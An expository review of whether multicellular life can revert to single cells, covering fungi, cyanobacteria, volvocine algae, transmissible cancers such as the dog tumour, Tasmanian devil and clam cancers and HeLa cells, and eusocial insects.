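When changing roles carried no penalty, permanent soma never evolved. An organism did better if it produced many somatic cells early, to speed up growth, and turned them back into germ cells before reproducing. An organism with permanent soma cannot do this, so faster growth leaves it with fewer offspring. But the flexible strategy involves many role changes, so a penalty on each change adds up. With such penalties, permanent soma evolved under some conditions, sometimes even when the penalty for turning soma back into germ was smaller than for the reverse. The organism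 also had to be large, and a small share of somatic cells had to be enough to help it.

A simple calculation shows why size matters. If every organism takes the same time *T* to mature and leaves *G* offspring, the population's growth rate is

λ = ln(*G*) / *T*.

An organism without soma that goes through ten rounds of cell division leaves 1,024 offspring. If half of its final cells are soma, it leaves 512, but it can match the original growth rate by maturing 10% sooner. An organism with only 32 cells would have to mature 20% sooner to make up for losing half its offspring.

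Zhang, Libby and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size*, reach a similar conclusion and support it with data from the volvocine green algae, a group that includes *Volvox*, which has somatic cells. They add that if soma improves survival, size and soma can reinforce each other, because larger organisms can support more soma and more soma favours a further increase in size. A lineage in which this happens could move steadily further from conditions in which a single cell would compete well.

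Division of labour may also evolve in small groups. Many earlier models predicted specialisation only when returns accelerate, meaning that doubling the effort a cell puts into one task more than doubles the result. Yanni and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, found that specialisation can also evolve with diminishing returns if each cell exchanges resources with only a few others. Cells in a branching cluster such as snowflake yeast have few direct connections, so they might specialise earlier than the older models suggest.

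In the model by Gao and colleagues, "irreversible" describes development and implies little about whether evolution can reverse the transition. A somatic cell can't produce germ cells during the organism's life, but the organism's offspring inherit the probabilities that control this change, and these can mutate. Every germ cell starts the next generation alone, so a mutation could still produce a single-celled revertant at that stage, even if the soma had been permanent. Permanent soma would prevent reversion only if the germ line had also lost abilities it needed to live alone, or if the resulting single cells competed badly.

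The order of mutations may determine whether a transition is reversed. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity*, which models organisms that form groups and protected cell types under environmental stress, identifies early mutations that could lock populations into group life or differentiation and make reversion less likely. Mutations that made either trait less harmful to fitness helped to maintain it. Reversion was also less likely when mutations with no effect on fitness could spread by chance. But mutations that improved growth or survival made a return to strictly single-celled life more likely, so continued adaptation could either help or hinder reversion.

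## Fungi, cyanobacteria and green algae: lineages that lost multicellularity

Experiments have followed groups of living cells for a few thousand generations at most. Some natural lineages were multicellular for many millions of years and still produced single-celled descendants. Because microbes leave few fossils that biologists can classify with confidence, the evidence for these reversions comes mainly from comparing living species.

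### Inferring a reversion from a family tree

Researchers compare DNA or protein sequences to work out how the species are related, and note which species are single-celled and which are multicellular. They then use a model of how often lineages gain and lose multicellularity to estimate whether each ancestor was single-celled or multicellular. If a multicellular ancestor has a single-celled descendant, the lineage between them must have lost multicellularity.

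The answer can depend heavily on the rates in the model. Suppose three species split from one ancestor at the same time, and two are now multicellular while the third is single-celled. Either the ancestor was multicellular and one lineage reverted, or it was single-celled and two lineages became multicellular independently. Let *g* be the chance that a single-celled lineage has become multicellular by the present, and *r* the chance that a multicellular one has reverted. The probability of ending up with these three species is

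*r*(1 − *r*)² if the ancestor was multicellular, and

*g*²(1 − *g*) if it was single-celled.

The table assumes that, before anyone looks at the species, both kinds of ancestor are equally likely.

| Chance of gain, *g* | Chance of reversion, *r* | Result if ancestor was multicellular | Result if ancestor was single-celled | Probability of a reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 90% |
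| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.147 | 0.0004 | 99.7% |

The species are the same in every row, yet the probability of a reversion ranges from under a quarter to near certainty. Researchers usually estimate the two rates from the tree, but a tree with only a few changes contains little information about them. Some instead use parsimony and choose the history with the fewest changes, which here is one reversion rather than two gains. A stricter version, Dollo parsimony, allows a trait to arise only once but disappear any number of times, so it would infer a reversion here whatever the true rates were.

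### Yeasts

The evidence for reversion is strongest in fungi. Most fungi grow as hyphae, thin tubes that lengthen at the tip and branch through soil, wood or other food. Yeasts are fungi that spend most or all of their lives as single cells, and are scattered among filamentous relatives in several distant parts of the fungal tree. The baker's yeast that researchers turned into snowflake clusters therefore had multicellular ancestors, and may form groups more readily than organisms whose ancestors were always single-celled.

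Nagy, Ohm and colleagues compared 59 genomes in *Latent homology and convergent regulatory evolution underlies the repeated emergence of yeasts* (2014) and examined five groups in which yeast forms had independently become dominant. By their Dollo parsimony counts, each group had gained about 100 to 640 genes and lost roughly 3,000 to 5,000. The number of losses varied with how they built the gene trees, but the yeast groups had conspicuously heavy losses each time.

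Many of the lost genes had helped fungi break down plant cell walls. Four of the five groups also lost all their hydrophobins, proteins that make fungal surfaces water-repellent and help hyphae grow out of water into air. Losses like these could make it harder for a yeast to return to its ancestors' way of life. If so, single-celled life has become entrenched. This would fit the 2016 ratcheting model, in which a ratchet can work in either direction.

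The genes a yeast needs to separate its cells are much older than the yeast groups. Nagy and colleagues traced the potential for yeast-like growth to an ancestor that lived about 770 million years ago, long before yeasts became dominant in any of the five groups. Gene regulation probably changed later. All five groups gained extra copies of genes for zinc-cluster proteins, which switch other genes on and off. Some of these proteins control the change between filaments and single cells. The extra copies could help suppress filaments, but this is still a hypothesis, since a few fungi that do not grow as yeasts have them too.

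Yeasts also kept many of the genes needed to grow as filaments. *Comparative genomics reveals the origin of fungal hyphae and multicellularity* (Kiss, Hegedüs et al., 2019) found that yeast groups had lost 35–46% of the genes involved in forming hyphae, compared with 46–59% of their other genes. The main exceptions were genes for adhesion and for transport along microtubules, the tracks along which material moves long distances inside a hypha. Budding and fission yeasts had lost the most transport genes, and their ability to form hyphae has also declined most.

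The retained genes are weaker evidence than they might seem that yeasts have kept the capacity for multicellularity. Half of the gene families that Kiss and colleagues studied are older than hyphae. *Phylogenomics of a new fungal phylum reveals multiple waves of reductive evolution* describes most hypha-forming genes as already present in single-celled relatives of fungi. Yeasts may have kept these genes for tasks that any cell must perform, such as controlling where it grows.

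Living yeasts provide more direct evidence. Most can still form hyphae or pseudohyphae (chains of elongated cells) under some conditions. According to *Genetic and environmental determinants of multicellular-like phenotypes in fission yeast*, the last common ancestor of budding and fission yeasts, which lived about 330 to 420 million years ago, was multicellular but could already switch to growing as separate cells. Both kinds of yeast still clump in liquid and grow filaments on agar.

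If the ancestor could switch between filaments and single cells, its descendants could become yeasts by spending more and more of their time in the single-celled form, without having to reinvent it. They have also done well as single cells, and the budding-yeast group has about 1,200 species according to *Unique trajectory of gene family evolution from genomic analysis*. An evolutionary tree cannot show whether the first yeasts displaced their filamentous relatives or moved into places where single cells did better, such as sugary liquids.

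When yeasts evolved to live as single cells, they took a new form rather than returning to the one fungi had before hyphae, as Dollo's law would lead one to expect. The single-celled chytrids, which split off early in fungal history, anchor themselves to their food with root-like threads and produce swimming spores. A yeast cell has no such threads and cannot swim.

### Cyanobacteria

Many cyanobacteria live as single cells, while others form filaments, some with specialised cells. In *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria* (2011), Bettina Schirrmeister and colleagues tried to reconstruct the history of cyanobacteria from one gene in 58 strains, half single-celled and half multicellular. They concluded that the first cyanobacteria were single-celled, that filaments evolved early, and that most living species descend from multicellular ancestors. They also inferred at least five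 reversions to single cells and at least one later return to multicellularity, in *Spirulina*.

One of the five reversions led to *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus*, tiny cells that drift in the open ocean. *Prochlorococcus* is probably the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth, so a lineage that loses multicellularity can thrive. The closest multicellular relative of *Prochlorococcus* in the tree is *Prochlorothrix*, a filamentous freshwater cyanobacterium.

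Schirrmeister and colleagues also varied the assumed rates of gain and loss. For one early ancestor, the probability of being multicellular ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. It was lowest when both rates were equal and high, because frequent changes erase traces of earlier states. Cutting both rates to a third raised the probability to 0.88. Parsimony favoured a multicellular ancestor in 68% of 10,000 plausible trees and a single-celled one in only about 0.1%.

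These tests addressed the rates, but the analysis still relied on a single gene, which can give a misleading tree. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, repeated the analysis with 756 proteins from 65 strains and again found at least five losses, with one or two regains. *Origin of marine planktonic cyanobacteria* also reports that filaments appeared early, and places a later return to single cells between about 2.0 and 1.4 billion years ago.

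Uyeda, Harmon and Blank (2016) dispute parts of this history. In *A Comprehensive Study of Cyanobacterial Morphological and Ecological Evolutionary Dynamics*, they placed the origin of sheathed filaments later and found that several groups changed position in the tree depending on which other species they included. This is a sign of long-branch attraction, an error in which fast-changing lineages look more closely related than they are. One of the unstable groups contains *Pseudanabaena*, a filamentous type that branches off early in the 2011 tree. If it actually branched off later, the evidence for an early multicellular ancestor is weaker, and some of the supposed revertants might always have been single-celled.

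Researchers also disagree about the root, the point where the tree first divides. Most place the single-celled *Gloeobacter* on one side and all other cyanobacteria on the other, but some studies have put *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus* in the place of *Gloeobacter*. In that case these ocean cells could have inherited their single-celled form from the first cyanobacteria, and the most successful of the five reversions would no longer count as a reversion. *The Order of Trait Emergence in the Evolution of Cyanobacterial Multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Landan and colleagues, 2020) compared the alternatives in 273 gene trees, most of which supported the *Gloeobacter* root.

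Hammerschmidt and colleagues also concluded that filaments had a single origin followed by losses, but their method assumes this. It assigns each trait to the last common ancestor of all the species that have it, as Dollo parsimony does. They support the assumption with a measure of how often traits changed, which implies about 20 changes among 199 species for a typical trait in their study. That number is equally consistent with repeated losses and repeated gains.

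Some reversions left traces. One group of cyanobacteria reproduces by dividing rapidly into many small cells called baeocytes, and biologists traditionally classed it with the single-celled types. In the tree by Hammerschmidt and colleagues, baeocytes appeared long after filaments. They also note that the baeocyte-forming *Gloeocapsopsis* shares features with filamentous relatives, including ways for cells to communicate. Together with the 2015 analysis, this evidence makes it likely that cyanobacteria reverted to single cells more than once, though the exact number is uncertain.

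### *Volvox* and its relatives

The volvocine green algae are useful for studying reversal because living species show many intermediate stages. *Chlamydomonas* is a single cell that swims with two whip-like flagella. *Gonium* usually has 8 or 16 similar cells. *Volvox carteri* is a hollow sphere with about 2,000 small, swimming somatic cells and up to 16 large reproductive cells.

In 2008, Matthew Herron and Richard Michod reconstructed the order in which volvocine algae acquired the traits that separate *Volvox* from *Chlamydomonas*. Traits that hold cells together and control their number evolved early, and sterile somatic cells and specialised reproductive cells evolved late. Some traits arose more than once, and some lineages lost traits they had gained.

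In 2021, Charles Lindsey, Frank Rosenzweig and Herron built a new tree from 40 genes. They concluded that multicellularity had arisen at least twice in the volvocine algae and specialised cells at least four times. As in the three-species example, a single origin could also explain the tree, but only if the single-celled species between the two multicellular groups had reverted from multicellularity. These algae therefore provide good evidence that individual steps can be undone, but no clear case of a return to single-celled life.

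A mutation can undo the last of these steps in the laboratory. In *Volvox carteri*, the gene *regA* stops somatic cells from growing and reproducing. When a mutation disables it, somatic cells develop normally and swim at first, but then lose their flagella, enlarge and divide as reproductive cells do. Each can produce a new *Volvox* on its own.

The mutant cell can reproduce again, but its daughter cells stay together and form a new *Volvox* sphere instead of living as single cells. A return to single-celled life would need further changes that made the daughters separate. The mutation is probably harmful outside the laboratory, because a colony whose somatic cells all start reproducing loses the flagella that keep it swimming near the light.

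The mutant cells first swim and then divide, much as a *Chlamydomonas* cell does. Ratcliff and colleagues mention volvocine algae as a likely case in which different cells took over roles that a single cell once performed at different times. Disabling *regA* seems to restore the old sequence inside each somatic cell. Losing the division of labour is thus a much smaller step than leaving the group, and a species could lose it without becoming any more likely to return to single-celled life.

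### Simple and complex multicellularity

These cases suggest that simple multicellularity can revert while complex multicellularity cannot. In *Life cycles as a central organizing theme for studying multicellularity*, Staps, van Gestel and Tarnita use "simple" for microscopic organisms with few cell types, including cyanobacteria and volvocine algae, and "complex" for large organisms with many cell types, such as most plants and animals. They add that many organisms fit neither description.

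The zygnematophytes, the closest algal relatives of land plants, live as single cells or unbranched filaments. In *The evolutionary origins of streptophyte multicellularity*, Darienko, Kunz and colleagues (2026) argue that the group's ancestor was multicellular, probably a branching filament, and may have reverted to single cells. Even without that first reversion, the reconstructed tree has several single-celled ancestors within the group. Darienko and colleagues also report repeated reversions in the Klebsormidiophyceae, a more distant group with simpler filaments.

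The zygnematophyte ancestor may have had plasmodesmata, the fine channels that connect the cells of land plants. Darienko and colleagues suggest that connections between cells start a ratchet, because cells come to depend on signals and materials from their neighbours. If the ancestor had these channels, its descendants escaped that ratchet, since nobody has reported plasmodesmata in zygnematophytes. But biologists do not know whether the channels in different groups share one origin, and the ancestor was far simpler than a moss or a fern.

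A mushroom counts as complex multicellularity because it is large and has specialised tissues, but it is a temporary structure that grows from a network of hyphae. *Innovation and constraint leading to complex multicellularity in the Ascomycota* describes *Neolecta*, a fungus that forms fruiting bodies although it belongs to the same branch as the fission yeasts. *Neolecta* and other complex fungi share key developmental genes that budding and fission yeasts lack. This suggests that both kinds of yeast descend from an ancestor with a rudimentary form of complex multicellularity.

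If that is right, complexity by itself does not prevent reversion. The fungal ancestor's ability to also grow as separate cells may have mattered more. When such a fungus loses its fruiting body, it loses one stage of life, and the others still work. An animal has no stage in which its cells feed and multiply on their own, so to revert, its lineage would have to recover abilities that selection may have stopped maintaining hundreds of millions of years ago.

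No known animal, land plant, or large brown or red alga has free-living single-celled descendants. This is weak evidence that complex multicellularity is hard to reverse, because on the usual count it arose only once in each of these four groups. If one in five multicellular lineages of any kind eventually left a surviving lineage that reverted to single-celled life, there would still be about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of these four had done so. Fungi could add to the sample, since Ratcliff and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 to 11 origins of complex multicellularity there, but because of the yeasts, it is unclear whether fungi fit the pattern.

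Counting origins also understates the evidence, because each origin produced many lineages that could have reverted. Animals alone include more than a million described species. If they had reverted as often as fungi did, biologists would probably have found some single-celled descendants. This is convincing evidence that animals rarely revert, but weak evidence about the cause, because all animals inherited the same basic body organisation and a single obstacle that arose early could explain the low rate across the whole group.

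Revertants might also have arisen and died out. If one new lineage of revertants appeared every 10 million years and lasted 5 million years on average without splitting, an average of half a lineage would exist at any moment, and the chance that none would be alive today would be about 61%. The absence of living revertants limits how often they arise and how long they last, but it doesn't show that none ever formed. We can see the yeasts and ocean cyanobacteria today partly because they flourished.

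Biologists could also have overlooked a living revertant. For a long time, they classified the myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, as single-celled organisms, until DNA and cell structure showed that they were relatives of jellyfish. Myxozoans still form multicellular spores and depend on hosts, so they are not free-living revertants, but they show how far an animal can depart from its ancestors' form. Researchers now identify many microbes from DNA in water and soil, and they would probably notice a single-celled animal this way unless its genes had changed almost beyond recognition. In nature, the animal cells known so far to outlive the bodies they came from are contagious cancers, which still need another animal to live in.

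## Animal cells and transmissible cancers

Contagious cancer cells can outlive the animal they came from because they have escaped controls that kill healthy cells outside their own body. A healthy liver cell in a pond would die long before it ran out of food. Animal cells have no rigid wall, so fresh water would flow in until the cell burst. A freshwater amoeba has no wall either, but it collects excess water in a small chamber and pumps it out. Liver cells have no pump like this because the kidneys keep the fluid around them at a nearly constant saltiness. That fluid also brings oxygen and nutrients and takes waste away.

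A warm nutrient solution with the right salts would solve these problems, but most animal cells would still die in it without signals from other cells. Papoli Yazdi, Siddiq and colleagues explain in *The Evolution of Interdependent Cell Cycles During the Transition to Multicellularity* that many animal cells start programmed cell death when neighbouring cells and the surrounding tissue stop signalling to them. Many cells also need to be attached to the mesh of proteins around them, and biologists call death after detachment anoikis.

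Anoikis benefits an animal because a cell that comes loose usually dies instead of growing in the wrong place. It is fatal to a cell that leaves the body, so it fits the description of a type 1 ratchet better than the raised death rate of snowflake yeast, which still allows a single cell to found a population. But the ratchet has a weakness, because anoikis depends on working genes and a mutation that disables one of them can save the cell.

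A free-living cell can still depend on other cells. *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled freshwater predator, releases a signal that it needs to survive. Papoli Yazdi and colleagues report that in thinly populated cultures the signal drifts away and the cells quickly die. They suggest that such signals may have been forerunners of those that animal cells exchange.

### How division came to depend on other cells

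Most of the machinery that controls cell division is older than animals. In single-celled organisms, whether a cell divides depends mainly on nutrients and its size. In all eukaryotes, a set of proteins called the TOR pathway detects amino acids and energy and promotes growth. According to Papoli Yazdi and colleagues, animals kept this pathway but added control by growth factors, signalling proteins from other cells that affect how much food a cell takes up and how active its TOR pathway is. An animal cell can therefore stop growing even when food is plentiful if no other cell signals to it.

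A second control acts just before a cell copies its DNA. In the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, a protein called RB links a cell's size to the number of times it divides. In animals, RB has come to respond to the needs of the body as well as to the cell's own size. It holds back the genes for DNA copying until growth factors set off a chain of reactions that inactivates it.

Changes to RB may have helped multicellularity evolve in the volvocine algae. In 2016, Erik Hanschen and colleagues put the RB gene of the colonial alga *Gonium* into *Chlamydomonas* cells that lacked a working copy, and the cells formed colonies.

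Specialised cells must also keep their identity when they divide. Chemical marks on DNA and its packaging proteins help keep the same genes active, as do genes that reinforce one another's activity. Signals from neighbouring cells also help stabilise a cell's identity. Even in animals with unusually flexible cells, regrowth depends on such signals. If a *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, is cut in half, each half grows into a complete animal, but a single cell normally cannot.

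### Cancer as a partial return to single-celled life

Cancer develops when mutations disable several of these controls. *Origin and evolution of animal multicellularity in the light of phylogenomics* describes a single-celled phase in the spread of many cancers. A cell leaves the tumour, survives without attachment because it has suppressed anoikis, and starts a new tumour elsewhere in the body.

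Some researchers regard cancer as an atavism, the reappearance of an ancestral trait. They propose that tumour cells reactivate programmes of gene activity from single-celled ancestors, which help them adapt and multiply. In 2017, Anna Trigos and colleagues tested this idea by estimating the ages of human genes. Genes with counterparts in yeast probably predate animals, and those found only in animals probably arose later. In seven types of solid tumour, the older genes were generally more active than in normal tissue and the newer ones less active.

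Later work looked at how the older and newer genes interact. Healthy tissues keep the two groups active in a consistent balance, and *Disruption of metazoan gene regulatory networks in cancer* reports that tumours alter this balance. In *Somatic mutations in early metazoan genes disrupt regulatory links*, Trigos, Pearson and colleagues (2019) traced many of the changes in gene activity to mutations that disrupt regulation between the two groups.

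These results are weaker evidence for an ancestral programme than they may seem. The older genes include those for copying DNA and making proteins, which any fast-growing cell needs. These genes also become more active in healthy animals during development and wound healing, so a tumour might show the same pattern just because its cells divide often.

Tumours also evolve abilities that no single-celled ancestor could have had. Many attract blood vessels or evade the immune system, and these abilities depend on features of animal bodies. Different tumours acquire different mutations, as we would expect if each lineage evolved separately.

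The loss of RB, which is common in cancer, is also hard to describe as a return to an ancestral state, because *Chlamydomonas* has its own version of RB and uses it to regulate division. A cell without RB therefore lacks a control that some single-celled organisms have. The evidence fits better with the view in *How the evolution of multicellularity set the stage for cancer* (Trigos, Pearson and colleagues, 2018) that the controls that made complex bodies possible also created weak points where mutations can cause cancer. Losing these controls lets a cell divide more freely, but it does not restore the abilities its distant ancestors used to live alone.

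### Contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils

Nearly all cancers die with their host. The known exceptions in nature are one lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least eight in clams, mussels and related animals (Hart, Yonemitsu and colleagues, 2023, *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria*).

The oldest known transmissible cancer is the canine transmissible venereal tumour, which spreads when dogs mate and is now found on every inhabited continent. In *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019) compared 546 tumours from 43 countries. They counted a type of mutation that accumulates at a steady rate and estimated that the tumours all descend from the cells of a single dog that lived 4,000–8,500 years ago, probably in Asia.

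Several early mutations may have freed the tumour from its first host's controls. Baez-Ortega and colleagues list mutations in the RB and PTEN genes among the likely early causes. PTEN normally restrains growth signals through the TOR pathway.

The tumour still relies on dogs for food, oxygen and a stable environment. It usually grows for a few months and then stops or shrinks. *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* notes that the tumour rarely kills dogs other than puppies and those with weak immune systems. It largely disappeared from many Western countries during the twentieth century, when people brought free-roaming dogs under control.

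The canine tumour's cells have also replaced their mitochondria with mitochondria from their hosts. Strakova, Ní Leathlobhair and colleagues (2016), in *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, found that the tumour had acquired mitochondrial DNA from host dogs at least five times in the past 2,000 years or so. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that harmful mutations build up in the tumour's mitochondria and that the lineage might not survive without replacements.

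The tumour has also acquired DNA from the nucleus of a host cell, but apparently only once. Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025) found a fragment with 133 complete protein-coding genes in tumours from Nepal and India, as reported in *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*. The fragment carried about 0.00069 mutations per site of a type that accumulates steadily, at about 0.00000034 per site per year, so the tumour acquired it roughly 2,000 years ago.

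The fragment contained a working copy of a gene that the tumour had lost, but a new mutation later disabled this copy. Gori and colleagues found no evidence that the fragment had a lasting effect on how the tumour's cells work. A lineage inside a host can therefore regain a lost gene and lose it again if the gene isn't useful there.

The two facial cancers of Tasmanian devils are much younger. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* dates the first, DFT1, to about 1986 and the second, DFT2, to about 2011. DFT1 spreads when devils bite one another, and it probably began in a Schwann cell, which wraps around nerve fibres. *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils* reports that DFT1 came from a female and DFT2 from a male. Some DFT2 tumours have since lost the Y chromosome.

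*Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils*, which covers 648 tumours, reports that the DFT1 lineage has also repeatedly lost a small chromosome. DFT1 cells in laboratory cultures repeatedly evolved similar genetic changes. They can therefore adapt to life outside a devil, but only while a laboratory supplies what the devil's body did. DFT1 has greatly reduced devil numbers, and it would disappear from the wild if it drove its only host to extinction.

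### Clams and mussels

The contagious cancers of clams and mussels come closest to independent life, because their cells probably drift through the sea from one host to the next, which takes them in as it filters water for food. The disease resembles leukaemia and is usually fatal.

Hart and colleagues estimate that the soft-shell clam's cancer is more than 200 years old, with a best estimate of 423. It has long affected clams on the Atlantic coast of North America, and Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026) report an outbreak in Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast, in *Atlantic to Pacific*. Researchers identified contagious cancers in mussels in 2016. One of these cancer lineages now infects four species around the world, probably because ships carried infected animals.

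Seawater is less dangerous to a clam cell than pond water is to a dog cell, because a clam's body fluid is about as salty as the sea. *Survival and Detection of Bivalve Transmissible Neoplasia from the Soft-Shell Clam* (Giersch, Hart and colleagues, 2022) reports that half the cancer cells kept in artificial seawater were still alive after about 13 days at 10 °C and about 20 days at 4 °C. Some cells from one clam survived for more than eight weeks. Sick clams also released large numbers of these cells, which accounted for at least 82% of the clam DNA in their tanks.

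The experiment measured survival, not growth, and nobody has shown that the cells can multiply in seawater. If half die every 13 days and none divide, about one in 20 will remain after eight weeks. The cells may also compete poorly with microbes. In tests lasting more than a few hours, bacteria and other microbes multiplied and made the results unreliable until Giersch and colleagues added antibiotics and an antifungal drug. A clam cell in the sea would have no such protection, although the tests were not designed to measure competition.

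The cancer cells have also lost their pseudopodia, which might have helped them feed. Healthy clam blood cells extend these temporary projections, which are like those an amoeba uses to crawl and engulf food, but Hart and colleagues found that the cancer cells are round and have none.

The ability to survive between hosts may have evolved further in some places. A 1989 study found that cancer cells from clams in Chesapeake Bay survived best at salinities of 10–15 parts per thousand, which quickly killed the cells from Maine that Giersch and colleagues tested. The bay is less salty than the Maine coast, so each group survived best in water like that around its hosts. However, the two groups may not belong to the same cancer lineage.

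### Which genes selection preserves

Researchers can estimate which genes a lineage still needs from the ratio of mutations that change proteins to mutations that do not, adjusted for how often each kind would arise by chance. A value near 1 suggests selection removes few protein-changing mutations, and a lower value means it has removed more. The table combines estimates by Hart and colleagues for clams, Baez-Ortega and colleagues for the dog tumour's nuclear genes, and Strakova and colleagues for its mitochondria.

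| Lineage and genes | Mutations counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy clams, all genes | Protein-changing | 0.45 |
| Clam cancer, all genes | Protein-changing | 0.98 |
| Dog tumour, all nuclear genes | Protein-changing | About 1 |
| Dog tumour, essential genes with only one copy | Protein-shortening | 0.33 |
| Dog tumour, mitochondrial genes | Protein-shortening | 0.19 |

In the dog tumour, selection has kept the mitochondria and the most basic cell functions working but has done little to preserve other genes. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found that 29% of protein-coding genes had, in at least one tumour, a mutation that probably cuts the protein short. Many of these genes may be useless to a tumour. For others, a second copy may make up for the damaged one, or selection may be too weak to remove the mutation because only some of a tumour's cells reach the next dog.

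Harmful mutations can then build up through Muller's ratchet, because a lineage that reproduces without sex cannot easily get rid of them. Unlike the mutations behind type 1 ratcheting, these provide no benefit. Baez-Ortega and colleagues suggest that the dog tumour may be slowly declining in fitness despite its worldwide spread. If any of the first dog's genes could have helped a cell live outside a host, selection has probably not protected them for thousands of years.

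### HeLa cells

HeLa cells have outlived the body they came from by growing in laboratories rather than in other hosts. In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge or consent. She died later that year, but researchers around the world still grow her cells. The cells spread when people move part of a culture to a fresh flask.

A human papillomavirus had inserted some of its genes into the tumour's DNA. One viral protein disables RB, and another causes the breakdown of p53, a protein that can start programmed cell death. HeLa cells have also lost the limit that stops most normal human cells from dividing after about 50 doublings. They typically have 70 to 80 chromosomes, sometimes more, instead of 46.

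HeLa cells compete very well in the laboratory. In the 1960s, the geneticist Stanley Gartler found that many cultures supposedly from different people were actually HeLa. A few stray cells could enter another culture and take it over. In 1991, Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa was a new microbial species, but few biologists accepted this.

HeLa cells compete poorly with microbes. They divide about once a day, while many bacteria can divide every half hour in the same nutrient-rich liquid. In 12 hours, a single bacterium could have nearly 17 million descendants, while most of the HeLa cells would not yet have divided.

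The cells also depend on laboratory care. In 1955, Harry Eagle showed that they could not grow without 13 amino acids, sugar, vitamins, salts and a small amount of blood serum. Baker's yeast, by contrast, can make all 20 standard amino acids from sugar and a simple source of nitrogen. Researchers have since bred HeLa cells that grow without serum or attachment to a surface, but these still need prepared nutrients, a steady temperature and protection from microbes.

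### Independent reproduction and independent living

These lineages have regained independent reproduction, because their cells leave descendants whether or not the original animal has offspring or is alive. But they still depend on a host or laboratory to maintain their environment. To live independently, they would have to find food, control their water balance and multiply without that support.

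Descriptions of contagious cancers differ partly because they emphasise different sides of this distinction. Hart and colleagues call these cancers single-celled organisms that reproduce asexually, while Baez-Ortega and colleagues describe the dog tumour as an obligate parasite. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats them as new evolving populations that escaped from the individuals that produced them. By contrast, Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, do not count the spread of these cancers as germline transmission, because the cancers' DNA does not reach the reproductive cells of a new generation of animals.

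Animal cells can probably regain independent reproduction more easily than independent living, because independent reproduction mostly requires the loss of controls. Many different mutations can disable RB or a gene needed for anoikis, the death of cells that detach, and an animal has an enormous number of cells where they can occur. Independent living would require new or restored abilities, such as catching bacteria and pumping out water, which a cell does not gain by surviving detachment.

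Selection inside a host also does little to favour such abilities. A dog tumour cell that could make more of its own amino acids would gain little, because the host's blood already supplies them, and making them might reduce its fitness. Clam cancers seem the most likely to become more independent, because their cells are already exposed to conditions outside a host. But selection on drifting cells mainly favours surviving until they reach another clam. It would favour feeding in the sea only if the cells could already get some benefit from the food there.

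## Ants, bees and termites: when workers can no longer live alone

Many insect workers can function as complete animals but cannot reproduce independently. A worker ant can walk, find food and regulate its own water balance, but in most species it cannot mate, so it cannot found a colony or leave daughters. A contagious cancer cell has the opposite limitation, since it can reproduce independently of the body it came from but cannot live without a host.

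Ants, termites, and some bees and wasps are eusocial. The biologist Edward O. Wilson popularised a definition of the term in 1971: members of a eusocial colony care for the young together, adults of at least two generations live together, and some members reproduce while others mostly work. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, object that this definition puts workers that could still breed in the same category as workers that never could.

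Suzanne Batra coined the word "eusocial" in 1966 for sweat bees. *Convergent and complementary selection shaped gains and losses of eusociality* (Jones, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical eusocial sweat bee colony as one queen with 2 to 12 workers. Any worker can mate and reproduce if the queen is gone. A worker that left could therefore start a nest alone.

In honeybees, a female larva develops into one of two physically distinct castes, queen or worker, depending on how the colony feeds it, and the adult cannot change caste. Workers do not mate, so they lack the sperm they would need to produce daughters. They can still lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males in bees, ants and wasps. The queen is dependent too, because she cannot start a nest without a swarm of workers.

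According to *Changes of division of labour along the eusociality spectrum in termites*, termite workers keep all their reproductive options in species that never forage outside the nest. In species that do forage outside, workers have fewer options or are sterile.

### The point of no return

Wilson suggested in the early 1970s that a complex insect society could pass a "point of no return", after which its members had accumulated too many interlocking adaptations to go back to solitary life. In 2005, Wilson and Bert Hölldobler placed this point at the appearance of a physically distinct worker caste and described a return after that as "impossible, or at least difficult and uncommon". Chenoweth, Tierney and colleagues (2007) quote this description in *Social complexity in bees is not sufficient to explain lack of reversions* and object that the idea is hard to test because it includes no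 clear mechanism that would stop a lineage from going back.

Jacobus Boomsma defended a stronger version in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* (2009), arguing that permanent castes evolved only in families whose two parents mated only with each other for life. A termite queen stays with one king. An ant, bee or wasp queen mates only at the start of her adult life and stores the sperm, so if she mates with one male, he fathers all her daughters even though he dies soon afterwards.

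The argument uses Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition under which natural selection favours helping relatives:

*b* × *r*ₛ > *c* × *r*ₒ

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings a helper rears, *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ are its genetic relatedness to siblings and offspring. With lifetime monogamy, both values of *r* average 0.5 and cancel out. Selection then favours helping whenever *b* is even slightly greater than *c*.

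If the queen instead mates with two males who father equal numbers of daughters, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, assuming equal numbers of brothers and sisters. A helper must then rear at least 1.33 extra siblings for each offspring it gives up, or 1.82 if the queen mates with ten males. If a queen could take a new mate later in life, helping could also become less valuable after a worker had committed to it, so selection would tend to preserve the worker's ability to breed. Boomsma's 2009 article compares lifetime monogamy with the single fertilised egg from which an animal body grows.

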